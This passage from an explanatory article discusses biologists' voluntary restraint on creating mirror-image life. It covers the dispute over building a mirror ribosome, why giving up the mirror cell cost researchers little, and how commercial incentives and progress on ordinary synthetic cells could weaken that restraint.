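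Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, considers mirror organisms far beyond present-day science. He wants people to distinguish them from mirror-image molecular biology, which could produce useful medicines. He and others think it is too early for a broad moratorium that would also cover this work. Adamala and colleagues tried to address this concern in advance by recommending no new restrictions on most research into mirror proteins and nucleic acids, but they proposed preventing the production of a few large components that would bring researchers close to making a mirror cell.

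### What stopping cost

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether to build a mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror version might make mirror-image drugs more efficiently than chemists can. Adamala would not build one, because she thinks too few obstacles to mirror life would then remain. Zhu thinks it is worth developing and would still be far from a living organism. Kay, who designs mirror-image drugs and once hoped to help create mirror life, is undecided.

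Almost everyone who takes the danger seriously agrees not to make a living mirror cell, but they disagree about mirror ribosomes. This is probably partly because some of them could use a mirror ribosome in their work, while nobody's current work required a mirror cell. The argument against the ribosome is also weaker. A ribosome on its own can't infect anyone, so the case against it depends on predicting what other people would do next.

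The living mirror cell was an easy goal to give up. Adamala and colleagues put it at least a decade away, and Smith told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people estimate it would cost another $500 million to $1 billion. The 2019 grant was less than 1% of that. Adamala and Glass wrote that very few laboratories were interested, so those who stopped had little reason to fear a rival finishing first. Smith thought a newcomer could probably become their country's expert on mirror-life policy within weeks or months.

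The researchers also kept most of their other work. Sebastian Oehm, another of the 38, co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins, according to BBC Science Focus, and their article's recommendations allow such businesses. Scientists who had looked forward to building a cell from scratch could still build an ordinary one. In 2025 the Sloan Foundation granted $551,442 for workshops of Build-A-Cell, a network of more than 100 scientists who work on ordinary synthetic cells, with Adamala as the lead investigator (Sloan Foundation, 2025). Zimmer and Hernandez (2026) reported in *The New York Times* on 1 July that Adamala's team had made simple ordinary cells that feed, grow, reproduce and compete for food.

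That success also makes the earlier restraint harder to maintain. Adamala and colleagues count progress on ordinary synthetic cells among the developments that bring mirror life closer, although they want most of this research to continue for its scientific value. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* cites the technical report's warning that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life if nobody raised serious concerns. Glass can imagine a drug company that promises to build mirror life safely and asks the public to trust its containment. Unlike the 2019 grant-holders, such a company would have investors and a nearly finished product to protect.
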